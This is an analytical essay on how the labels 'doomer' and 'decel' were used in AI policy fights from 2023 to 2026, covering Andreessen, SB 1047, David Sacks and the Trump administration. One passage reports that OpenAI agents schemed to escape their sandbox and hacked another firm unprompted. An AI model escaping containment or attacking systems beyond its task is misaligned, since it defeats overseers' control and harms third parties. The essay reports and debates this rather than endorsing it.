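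The critics also think that the warnings serve the companies. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, told Wong that talk of extinction makes a product seem more powerful. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, expected AI companies to "shape, hollow out, and effectively sabotage" any new agency they asked for. Altman had given her some grounds for suspicion when, days after urging the US Senate to regulate AI, he said that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union if its rules were too strict, though he soon took this back. These critics want a different kind of regulation, with published training data, liability for harmful output, and enforcement of existing civil rights law. Accelerationists used the same word for their opponents but wanted almost none of that regulation.

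The self-interest argument works best against executives. Bender asked why anyone who thought AI so dangerous would still be building it. This is a fair question for Altman, but it doesn't apply to Yudkowsky, who wants everybody to stop. Wong himself accepted that some of the people who signed the statement were sincere, among them Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research. Even when a company profits from a warning, that is only a reason to check the warning more carefully.

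Torres also argues, in Salon, that doomers started the race they complain about. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who considers AI the biggest risk of the century, was an early investor in DeepMind and led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, in 2006. DeepMind's future founders met the investor Peter Thiel at the 2010 summit, and he gave them their first funding. Altman later wrote, partly as a tease, that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Torres explains the apparent contradiction by saying that many of these people thought somebody would build AGI eventually, so it might as well be them. Torres concludes that politicians should listen to people other than the doomers.

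If Torres is right, early warnings about AI helped to create the companies that now worry the people who gave those warnings. This history is embarrassing for them, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Torres also suggests that without the doomers there would probably be no AGI race at all. That is much harder to support, because many people who had never attended Yudkowsky's conference also contributed to the research that made chatbots possible.

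This argument also relies heavily on the label "doomer". Tallinn funded AI companies and Yudkowsky asked governments to shut them down, but the argument puts both in one camp that says one thing and does another. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* makes a similar complaint about TESCREAL, an acronym that Torres and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru use for a bundle of ideologies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. It objects that Torres treats anyone who believes one of these ideas as though they believed them all.

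People were still making the argument in October 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complains that journalists deferred to Coxon because he had worked on the technology. Ball thinks that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everybody else, and that critics should attack this framing instead of debating probabilities. He suspects that the companies have come to believe their own myth.

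If they do believe it, the warnings are at least not a sales trick. It is also doubtful that the story comes from the industry. Ball's own examples of earlier warnings include Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling AI. The worry is common among the researchers in AI Impacts' survey, which probably underrepresents staff of the leading companies. Perhaps the researchers picked up the idea from the industry, but Ball would need to show that.

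Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether stories about extinction distract people from AI's immediate harms. Their PNAS paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their plans in advance, so they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits, and then rated how much various dangers worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction.

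This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which ordinary readers can only worry so much, so worrying about extinction makes them worry less about other problems. Raji and Whittaker were mostly talking about institutions. Legislatures have limited hearings and foundations have limited budgets, so extinction could still crowd out other problems there even if the public worries about both. A few headlines in a survey are also much less exposure than years of coverage.

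### Two camps

In 2023, the press described two different disputes over AI as fights between doomers, who feared extinction, and an opposing camp. In the spring and summer, the opponents were critics who worried about AI's present harms. In November, they were people who wanted to accelerate AI development, and the critics of present harms were mostly absent from that account.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024; first version December 2023) objects to the earlier picture. It calls the two sides "Ethics" and "Alignment" and treats both as stereotypes, though it accepts that there is a real disagreement beneath them. People on the Alignment side expect that someone will eventually be able to build AI that nobody can control, while people on the Ethics side consider this negligible or impossible for the foreseeable future. But both sides distrust technology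 companies' commitment to safety and support many of the same policies. Their views also vary on questions that don't divide neatly between the two camps, such as whether open-source models are dangerous and whether recent progress is a real step change.

Bristow and colleagues worry that when people sort themselves into such groups anyway, stereotyping becomes easier and there are fewer "surprising validators", people whose support for a claim carries weight because it is unexpected. Suppose a researcher known for her work on racist hiring software says she also fears that humans will lose control of AI. Her colleagues may listen to her when they wouldn't listen to Yudkowsky. If saying so gets her called a doomer, she has a reason to keep quiet, and her colleagues may never hear the argument from someone they trust.

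Their essay isn't about accelerationists, but others raised a similar objection to the November coverage during the crisis. The University of Edinburgh's *OpenAI corporate chaos reveals the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’*, a column by Gina Helfrich that first appeared in The Scotsman on 22 November, calls the two camps overly simplistic. Helfrich points out that boomers and doomers both believe AGI is close. She doesn't believe this, and would rather regulators dealt with biased models, their water and carbon footprints, and the psychological harm to the gig workers who clean up their data. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, a newsletter essay by Molly White, likewise treats effective altruism and effective accelerationism as a thin philosophical cover for Silicon Valley's usual impulses.

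Helfrich used the vocabulary despite her objection. She describes doomers as "consumed with anxiety" and writes that the British government seems to be in their thrall. The Economist built its article around the two camps but conceded that Meta and Apple didn't fit. Altman was hard to place as well. DT Next's *The Automation Race*, a syndicated copy of Roose's column, recounts that Altman once joked to Beff Jezos, "you cannot out-accelerate me". Eight months before Roose's column appeared, Weiss-Blatt had put Altman at the top of her list of doomers.

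## Why did investors and technology companies use them?

Investors used "doomer" to discredit calls for AI regulation. The most influential of them was Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (also called a16z), invests in AI companies. He published two long essays in 2023. Only one uses "doomer", though it does so freely, and neither uses "decel".

### Baptists and bootleggers

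A week after the statement that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war, Andreessen (2023) offered an explanation in *Why AI Will Save the World* for why so many people were suddenly afraid. He argues that new technologies usually set off a moral panic. He grants that many of these technologies have also done real damage, but thinks a panic inflates reasonable concerns until nobody can deal with them sensibly.

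Andreessen then borrows an idea from economics. During Prohibition in the 1920s, devout Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they believed drinking was ruining society, while bootleggers profited because the ban removed their legal competitors. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if new rules kept start-ups and open-source developers out of the market.

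According to Andreessen, the bootleggers tend to win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking reform of 2010. Its supporters promised to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and those banks are now much larger.

On this argument, even if AI is as dangerous as the Baptists think, the law they get could mainly protect the biggest companies. That is a good reason to read a bill closely and check whom it would exempt, but a weaker reason to have no bill at all. The banks grew after the Dodd-Frank Act passed in 2010, but that doesn't show that the Act caused their growth.

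Andreessen then blurs his two groups. He says some apparent Baptists are really bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to attack AI. He writes that professional AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers "are paid to be doomers". A salary can give someone a reason to exaggerate, but the writer Alan Jacobs objects, in his notes on a copy of the essay, that the same test applies to Andreessen, whose firm makes money when AI companies grow. Jacobs also followed one of the links Andreessen gives as evidence of paid attacks, and found a Stanford project whose researchers reported many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern.

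Andreessen says that questioning motives isn't enough, and he calls the fear of extinction itself a category error. He argues that AI is mathematics and code, isn't alive, and has no evolved drive to survive, so it can't decide to kill anyone. He also asks what observation would prove the doomers wrong. That question is his better point, and Heidy Khlaaf has made a similar complaint. His category-error argument doesn't address the usual worry, which is about a system that pursues a badly chosen goal very competently. A system can pursue a goal competently without being alive, as chess programs do when they beat people.

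He then returns to motives, comparing the "AI risk cult" to religious movements that expect the end of the world and saying its members have whipped themselves into a frenzy.

Andreessen's essay uses "doomer" broadly, for people who expect AI to kill everyone, people who worry about hate speech and misinformation, and people who expect mass unemployment. His usage therefore covers many of the present-harm critics, some of whom were themselves calling other people doomers. Near the end he complains of a "wall of fear-mongering and doomerism" that portrays engineers as villains.

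He accepts that one danger is real, that AI will help bad people do bad things, and he would respond by enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence. He most fears that China will dominate AI, so he wants American companies of every size to build as fast as they can, with no regulatory barriers for open-source software.

### Lives lost to delay

Andreessen (2023) published the second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, on 16 October 2023. He argues that technology is the only lasting source of economic growth and that more technology can solve any material problem. He says AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire in war, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". If people die because an AI that would have saved them was blocked, he calls their deaths a form of murder.

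Whether or not "murder" is the right word, delaying a life-saving technology does have victims, and people who propose a delay ought to count them. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a six-month pause delayed the whole benefit by six months, the pause would lead to about 3 million deaths. The world has about 8 billion people, so the pause would save at least that many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by a little under 0.04 percentage points (3 million divided by 8 billion). Someone who puts that chance at 10% might well think a pause could lower it by that much.

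Andreessen would presumably answer that a pause can't lower a risk that doesn't exist. But then his claim about murder depends on his earlier claim that AI can't turn on us, so it won't persuade anyone who rejected that claim. The calculation also leaves out that a pause on training the largest models wouldn't stop hospitals from using the AI they already have, and that a pause in one country might only let another take the lead.

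Andreessen does not use "doomer" or "decel" in the manifesto, but he uses "deceleration" twice, once in the sentence about lives and once in a list of enemies that also includes "de-growth" and "depopulation". He describes a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" conducted under names that include "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He says the enemies are bad ideas rather than bad people, but a few paragraphs later he says that people captured by these ideas suffer from resentment, bitterness and rage, and need help to escape.

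Andreessen left the insults out of his manifesto, but readers could supply them, and he later passed one on during a dispute. A reporter for 404 Media, a technology news site, expected to be called a "decel" for criticising the manifesto, and argued that Andreessen was attacking a strawman because most reasonable people like technology. A month later, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Andreessen posted "E/acc!" and reposted a thread that began with Matt Parlmer's attack on "doomer people", as Lichtenberg reported.

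Andreessen's audience included lawmakers. When the manifesto came out, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was listening to his views and was about to host him as a star guest at a forum on AI, according to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023).

### "e/acc" in a profile

By early September 2023, Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had both added "e/acc" to their profiles on X. The Irish Times (2023) took the tag as a signal of support for what it called an obscure philosophy. According to DT Next, Andreessen also joined the movement's live audio discussions and said that he believed in effective accelerationism. He put Beff Jezos and Bayeslord at the top of the manifesto's list of "patron saints".

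Some people probably added the tag without having a view on thermodynamics. In *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic account published in The New Atlantis in early 2024, Nadia Asparouhova says that some prominent supporters added it "as a sign of solidarity", and that many of the technologists who liked e/acc didn't work on AI. She traces its appeal to the backlash of the 2010s, when the public began to blame technology companies for high rents, loneliness and the outcome of the 2016 election. Engineers had been told they were bad people, and Beff Jezos wanted an ideology in which they were heroes. Andreessen had called AI engineers heroes, "every one", at the end of his June essay.

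Asparouhova gives "decel" a different target, describing decels as people with a passive, overly cautious approach to the future. Within technology, the description best fits employees of the biggest companies who chase promotions instead of building something, Asparouhova says. A decel in this sense may have no opinion about extinction. People embraced e/acc partly to set themselves apart from decels of this kind.

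Investors also choose whom to fund, so the tag could matter to a founder looking for money. Founders could see from Tan's profile that he liked ambition and disliked hand-wringing, and perhaps that he would be less receptive to a company built around caution. But nobody seems to have shown that he or Andreessen turned anyone down for being a doomer.

### A fight over a law

In 2024 the debate turned to a specific bill, California's Senate Bill 1047, written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. The bill would have required developers to test these models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction or attack the power grid, and to take reasonable steps against any they found. The state senate passed it in May by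 32 votes to 1.

The fight about SB-1047 became nasty over the summer. Wiener compared it to the gang war in *West Side Story* and admitted that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is" (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*).

The clearest evidence that opponents said "doomer" is a letter from Wiener himself. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress who had criticised the bill, that certain opponents "regularly dismiss bill supporters as 'doomers'" worried about science fiction. He didn't name them. Goldman used the word when she described the dispute herself, but none of the opponents she quoted did.

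Opponents who criticized the bill under their own names often made the same point in other words. After someone posted a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism, Tan replied "EA just doing EA things", Goldman reports. The libertarian magazine Reason ran the headline *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. Dean W. Ball's *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* also linked the bill to effective altruists, and its introduction accused Wiener of defending their position. A reader could learn from any of these who was behind the bill and what sort of people they were, but not what was in it.

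But Ball had objections to the text as well. He complained that unelected officials would write vague guidelines and that developers would be liable for crimes other people committed with their models. Many opponents never needed a label. Andrew Ng, who founded Google's AI research group Google Brain, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, all came out against the bill. Goldman sets out the main complaints:

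- The bill regulated models rather than their uses, so a developer might have to answer for what a customer did after modifying one.
- Its standards were vague, yet developers had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury.
- Small companies and open-source projects would suffer, which would leave AI to a few rich firms and help China catch up.

Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI, supported the aim of making developers accountable, but he worried about public bodies and volunteer research groups that train large models together without a corporation's lawyers. His worry doesn't seem to come from contempt for doomers. Opponents also told Fortune (2024) that burdensome rules and fines would stifle innovation across the country.

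Wiener distanced himself from the label. He told Lofgren that, whatever people thought about "Terminator" risks, the bill was about other dangers, such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the banking system. He wasn't neglecting today's harms either, because California's legislature was considering some 30 other AI bills, including ones on deepfakes and discrimination, and several of the companies that opposed SB 1047 opposed some of those too. He also said that developers needed to be able to shut down a model only while it was still in their possession, so open-source developers wouldn't have to recall copies from other people's computers.

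Wiener said that the label didn't fit his bill. This was sensible politics, but it didn't challenge the insult itself, because he did not say that a person who fears extinction might also deserve a hearing.

The fight over SB 1047 also tested Andreessen's theory. If regulation mostly serves the large companies, they should have wanted this bill, and some critics did accuse them of drafting it. Wiener replied that they "have not been cheerleading for this bill, to put it mildly", according to Transformer's *Wiener*. The trade association TechNet opposed it, as did the AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM back. OpenAI announced its opposition in August. Anthropic at first withheld its support, but after amendments it told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Most of the supposed bootleggers therefore opposed the bill, as Andreessen did. One could still argue that they had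 misjudged their own interests, or that a later regulator would have bent the rules in their favour, but the theory would then fit almost any behaviour, which is the fault Andreessen finds with the doomers.

Both sides said the public agreed with them. Supporters cited polls in which most Californians favoured the bill, although advocacy groups that backed it had published those polls. Semafor reported that Martin Casado, who leads AI investment at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote on X that there was a "massive public outcry" against the bill.

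Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) used neither "doomer" nor "decel". He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wrote that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting and would hold even basic functions to strict standards. He mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and warned against curtailing innovation.

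Investors had already made some of these arguments. The worry about smaller models is almost the opposite of theirs, since it implies that the bill should have covered more. Newsom also wrote that he disagreed with anyone who thought there was no problem to solve, and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Wiener complained that the governor had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, blamed the power of a "deep pocketed tech industry" in a statement published with the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Lobbying may have mattered a great deal, but we can't tell how much from the veto message, and nothing in it suggests that the word "doomer" was decisive.

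### Campaign money and Nvidia

The investors then spent money on elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the founding backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that supports candidates friendly to AI development and opposes those who want stricter state laws. It started with commitments of more than $100 million, and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York assembly member running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a safety law for the most advanced models.

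The donors fit the theory of Baptists and bootleggers poorly. In 2023 Andreessen warned that the heads of big AI companies would use regulation to shut out start-ups. Two years later, Andreessen's firm and the president of the best-known of those companies were both paying to defeat a candidate who had regulated AI.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, made a version of Andreessen's complaint on the podcast No Priors in January 2026. Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI companies use for training. Huang said that well-respected people had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative", and that constant talk about the end of the world frightened people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. He also distrusted AI executives who ask governments for regulation, because he thought they had a conflict of interest.

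Huang also has a financial interest, since Nvidia sells more chips when companies build more AI. His point about investment could still be right, because making a system reliable costs money and a frightened investor might fund neither the system nor the work on its safety. But fear also leads people to pay for safety research, and Huang did not estimate which effect is larger.

### Interest or belief?

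The cynical explanation is that people who own shares in AI companies want fewer rules, and that it is easier to make advocates of rules look ridiculous by calling them "doomers" than to answer them one at a time. The best evidence is how closely the investors' demands match their investments. Andreessen wants no barriers to start-ups or open-source software, and his firm funds start-ups, many of which build on open-source models. He applies the label to people who fear extinction, unemployment and hate speech, who have little in common except that they might support a law he opposes. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, told Semafor that it was no surprise investors wanted to avoid regulation, but that their interests shouldn't be confused with the public's.

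Andreessen is also selective about fear. He mocks people who are frightened of AI, but calls Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all and uses it to argue for developing AI faster.

On the other reading, the investors mean what they say. Lichtenberg notes that Andreessen praised technology in writing in 2011 and 2020, before the chatbot boom gave him so much to gain from doing so. According to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, his manifesto only formalised a position that had already caught on among technology executives and anonymous posters. Most of those posters had no investments to protect. The movement began with engineers who complained at night about their jobs at large companies. Beff Jezos did later found an AI company, but he sold his car and moved back in with his parents to do it, which people don't usually do for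 the sake of a lobbying strategy.

Nuclear power is the example these believers care about most. It produces almost no carbon emissions, and Andreessen calls the failure to build more of it perhaps the most catastrophic mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. He recalls that in 1973 President Nixon wanted 1,000 American reactors by 2000. He blames the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that people should prove a new technology safe before using it, and says its inventors wanted to stop nuclear power. That history is doubtful, because the principle is usually traced to West German environmental policy in the 1970s, where air pollution was a central concern. High construction costs also did a lot to stop new reactors.

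The main point still holds despite these corrections. Where countries burned coal because their citizens feared reactors, the smoke killed people, and hardly anyone blamed the campaigners for those deaths. Someone who took that lesson to heart could see a proposed pause on AI as the same mistake and call its supporters doomers in good faith.

We can't tell from the lesson of nuclear power whether the worst AI accident would be similar in scale. A reactor accident can ruin a region, whereas the people Andreessen calls doomers worry about an accident that would kill everyone. Caution may well cause needless deaths if they are wrong, but the comparison with reactors badly understates the danger if they are right.

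Investors' financial interests are hard to separate from their beliefs because both nearly always lead them to the same position. An investor who thinks AI will save lives will put money into it, and will then have a second reason to dislike anyone who wants to slow it down. Either motive would have led Andreessen Horowitz to oppose SB 1047, so its opposition doesn't show which one mattered. A better test would be a rule that slowed AI as a whole but protected the firm's own companies from competition. If the firm fought that rule as hard as it fought SB 1047, there would be much stronger evidence that its beliefs were sincere.

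## How did they become government language?

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener wrote the word "doomer" when he complained that opponents were dismissing his bill's supporters that way. David Sacks, President Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, appears to have been the first senior official to call people doomers himself, in June 2025. Earlier cases may exist, because nobody seems to have systematically searched legislators' and ministers' statements and posts.

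Sacks is a venture capitalist, a former PayPal executive and a co-host of All-In, a podcast with a large following among technology investors. He said "doomer" repeatedly, while Trump and Vice President JD Vance dismissed fears about AI risk in different terms. Journalists often used the word themselves, so a headline about a politician and doomers is weak evidence that the politician said it.

| Date | Speaker | Words | Who supplied "doomer"? |
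|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Vance | "hand-wringing about safety" | Nobody at the time |
| June 2025 | Sacks | "doomer cult" | Sacks, as CNN's headline quotes him |
| August 2025 | Sacks | "The Doomer narratives were wrong" | Sacks |
| October 2025 | Sacks | "fear-mongering" | Nobody |
| November 2025 | Sacks | "Doomer Industrial Complex" | Sacks |
| January 2026 | Sacks | "fit of pessimism" | Fortune |
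| May 2026 | Unnamed source on a White House order | "just something doomers wanted" | The source |
| September 2026 | Trump | "hoax", "sick conspiracy" | Headline writers |

None of these speakers said "decel".

### Sacks takes up the word

Vice President Vance made the remark in a speech in Paris. In the same speech, he suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Andreessen had earlier made the same argument about bootleggers.

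Two months later, on 4 April 2025, the news site 404 Media applied "decel" to Trump in an article about a "decel president". Two days earlier he had announced tariffs on imports from nearly every country, and on 3 April the site had reported economists' warnings that the tariffs would raise the price of a new games console "and everything else". Trump wanted American AI companies to move fast, so he doesn't fit Cambridge Dictionary's definition of a decel. He fits only the broader definition in Gulf Times, which covers anyone who stands in the way of progress. Under that definition, a president who imposes a tariff that makes data centres more expensive is a decel, whatever he thinks about AI.

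Sacks first used "doomer" in an argument about jobs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had warned that AI could push unemployment as high as 20% within a few years. According to Struyk, in *Trump AI czar hits back at ‘doomer cult’ and mass-unemployment fears*, Sacks replied at an Amazon conference in Washington that replacing a whole human job was very hard and replacing pieces of one was easier. Like Andreessen in 2023, he used the same word for people who expect extinction and people who expect layoffs.

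His post of August 2025 is the most substantial argument that any official attached to the word. The doomers, he wrote, had expected one leading model to improve itself suddenly and leave both its rivals and humanity behind. He gave four reasons for thinking them wrong, which Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, sets out:

- Five American companies kept overtaking one another, and their best models performed about equally well.
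- Open-source models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, which made a monopoly less likely.
- Start-ups were building specialised products on top of general models, so no single system was capturing all the value.
- Models still needed people to supply context, write careful prompts and check the output. At setting their own objectives, they were "still at zero".

The first three reasons count against a forecast in which one system suddenly takes everything, but many people who fear AI don't make that forecast. If any of five competing companies might build a system that nobody can control, competition spreads commercial power but also makes such an accident more likely. Open-source models add to the risk because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them.

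The fourth reason has held up worst. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’* recounts that the OpenAI agents that hacked another firm in July 2026 had first schemed to escape the isolated environment OpenAI had built to contain them. Sacks could still say that people had set the task, but nobody had told the agents to attack another firm in order to do well at it. That behavior is much closer to what doomers had worried about than a model that waits for its next prompt.

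He also called apocalyptic predictions of job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself". Lichtenberg countered with a survey in which an employment consultancy found a 140% jump in layoffs that July and linked nearly half of them to AI and "technological updates". A single month is weak evidence, and a company cutting staff may prefer to blame new technology.

In October Sacks attacked Anthropic on X after Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, published an essay saying he was optimistic about technology and also deeply afraid of what AI was becoming. Sacks said the company was using "fear-mongering" to pursue regulatory capture (bending regulation to serve the companies it is meant to control). He also blamed it for a frenzy of state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Clark told Bloomberg he found the attack perplexing. A week later Amodei pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic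 had supported that year, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

Amodei's answer rightly focuses on whom a law burdens. A company that wanted to use regulation against start-ups would hardly choose a law that exempts nearly all of them. Anthropic could still have had subtler motives, such as burdening its few rivals of similar size or looking responsible to customers. Sacks didn't say "doomer" in this post, but his charge was harsher than the one in August, because it accused Anthropic of spreading fear in bad faith, as a strategy, rather than of being mistaken.

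### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks extended that charge to a whole field. He wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had produced public distrust of AI, which he said was not organic. The phrase adapts "military-industrial complex", President Eisenhower's 1961 term for the alliance of armed forces and arms makers that he feared would gain too much influence over government.

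Sacks claimed that a few rich donors pay for much of the work on AI risk, and that this money explains why Americans distrust AI. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, and the evidence for it is far weaker.

For his claims about funding, Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the seven-item checklist for doomers in 2023. She has since mapped hundreds of think tanks, nonprofits and other groups that work on existential risk. According to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Weiss-Blatt traces much of their funding to a few donors in effective altruism: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud over the collapse of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. She puts their combined spending at more than $1 billion and names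 Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's organisation, as "by far" the largest donor.

Open Philanthropy (soon afterwards renamed Coefficient Giving) objected to being portrayed as a promoter of doom, but its statement to Fortune didn't dispute the sums. A spokesperson said technology had drastically improved human well-being, and that AI had enormous potential but also posed "some unprecedented risks". The spokesperson added that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view, and that the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage those risks.

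The first claim is broadly right, and it matters. If a handful of donors fund most of the think tanks in a field, a legislator who consults five of them may hear the same opinion from all five. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the movement is top-down rather than grassroots.

But the $1 billion was spent to "study or mitigate" a risk, and some of it pays for technical research on making AI systems do what people intend, not for publicity. Roytburg reports that Open Philanthropy has funded such research at AI companies. Bankman-Fried is also an unlikely funder of the campaign Sacks described, because FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and several months before extinction became a regular subject in the news.

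Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a newsletter about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the field was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggest. The map lists hundreds of separate organisations, and shared language doesn't prove that anyone coordinates them. But shared funding can influence them without coordination, because a group that hopes for another grant can guess what its donor would like to read.

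To support the second claim, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought that AI did more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. He attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

The figures come from a report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, but other numbers in it fit his explanation badly. Optimism was about as low in Canada (40%) and lower in the Netherlands (36%). Two months later, Sacks himself acknowledged that AI optimism was "a lot lower" in Western countries generally. He might answer that warnings written in English also reach people in other countries, and that the same donors also fund groups in Europe.

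The trend over time is harder for Sacks to explain. The American figure rose by four points between 2022 and 2024, and the Canadian one by eight. In those years, hundreds of executives and researchers signed the extinction statement and newspapers began writing about doomers. Americans therefore became slightly more optimistic about AI at the height of the donors' alleged propaganda campaign. Optimism might have risen further without the warnings, but Sacks offered no evidence that it would have.

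It is also unclear why China should be the standard for undistorted public opinion. Its government promotes AI and controls the press. The survey was conducted online, and online samples in China tend to be more urban and better educated than the population. One could argue about equally well from the same 44-point gap that Chinese opinion is the manufactured one.

A campaign about extinction should also make people worry about extinction, but Adelstein said most people feared "cheating, bias, job loss", which the billionaires don't talk about. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi support him, but they also partly support Sacks, because headlines about catastrophe did make people more worried about it. Donors who pay for such warnings may well have made extinction a more familiar fear.

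Sacks's own later work also fits Adelstein's view. In March 2026 he presented a national policy framework for AI and promised voters that it would deal with "the 4 Cs": child safety, community, creators and censorship. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that is very critical of him, reported the list. It also cites an NBC poll in which only 26% of Americans had a positive view of AI, and describes local protests against data centres over pollution and electricity bills. The list doesn't include human extinction, which a politician trying to win the public back would presumably have addressed if a doomer campaign had been the main source of public distrust.

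Adelstein also pointed out that a warning isn't false just because rich people agree with it. Many of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed share the worry. Sacks might not trust the survey, because AI Impacts has received grants from Open Philanthropy, but the answers came from the researchers.

### From adviser to council chair

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Sacks said he worried that the United States could lose the AI race in a "fit of pessimism". His examples were Senator Bernie Sanders' call for a moratorium on building data centres and the prospect of "1,200 different AI laws in the states". *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reports that Sacks considered the "AI doomer mindset" a "self-inflicted injury", but only the second phrase is presented as a direct quotation from him. The article adds that Ron DeSantis, the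 Republican governor of Florida, also wanted limits on data centres. Both politicians could object to the size and electricity use of data centres without believing that AI would take over.

Sacks left the adviser's post on 26 March 2026. He had held it as a special government employee, a temporary status that allows 130 days of work a year, and members of Congress had been asking how he counted his days. Trump had announced the day before that Sacks would co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members include Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. By June Sacks was stepping back from day-to-day involvement while a broader group of officials took over, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). He therefore made his later remarks as a presidential adviser outside the White House staff, though he could still reach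 the president by phone.

By then some of his former colleagues were less sure that the danger was imaginary. That spring Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model exceptionally good at breaking into secure computer systems, and some members of the administration now wondered whether the government should inspect models before their release. A Platformer headline called this reaction the administration's "AI doomer moment", though a year earlier the administration had laughed at doomers. Platformer's columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

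They drafted an executive order, and on 21 May Trump postponed signing it. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said the order was unnecessary and "just something doomers wanted". Here the word was a reason to oppose a particular measure inside the government, which makes it more consequential than a post on X. But the source's main explanation was that Trump "just hates regulation". Sacks "hated" the order too, and he, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk spoke to the president in the hours before the postponement. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

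Officials were divided over how far the order should go. One told The Daily Beast (*Rift emerges inside White House over AI regulation*) that Sacks wanted a more hands-off approach, while Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, thought the order didn't go far enough. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was caught between them. Hegseth isn't known as a doomer, so if he wanted stronger oversight of AI than the draft offered, doomers weren't the only people who wanted the order.

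Trump signed a weaker version of the order in June. The draft had given the government 90 days to review a new model, and Sacks and industry leaders had warned that three months was an eternity in AI (Basu, 2026, *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*). That objection addressed the text of the order and was much better than the remark about doomers.

### "The whole thing is a hoax"

At first, Trump treated the people warning about AI as simply wrong. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, posted a warning about extinction that drew more than 150 million views, and reporters asked the president about it. "It's going to be fine," he said. "We'll always have something to stop them. We'll have a little gear. Boom." Two days later he said that he had no concerns about the pace of AI, only about what would happen if America didn't win.

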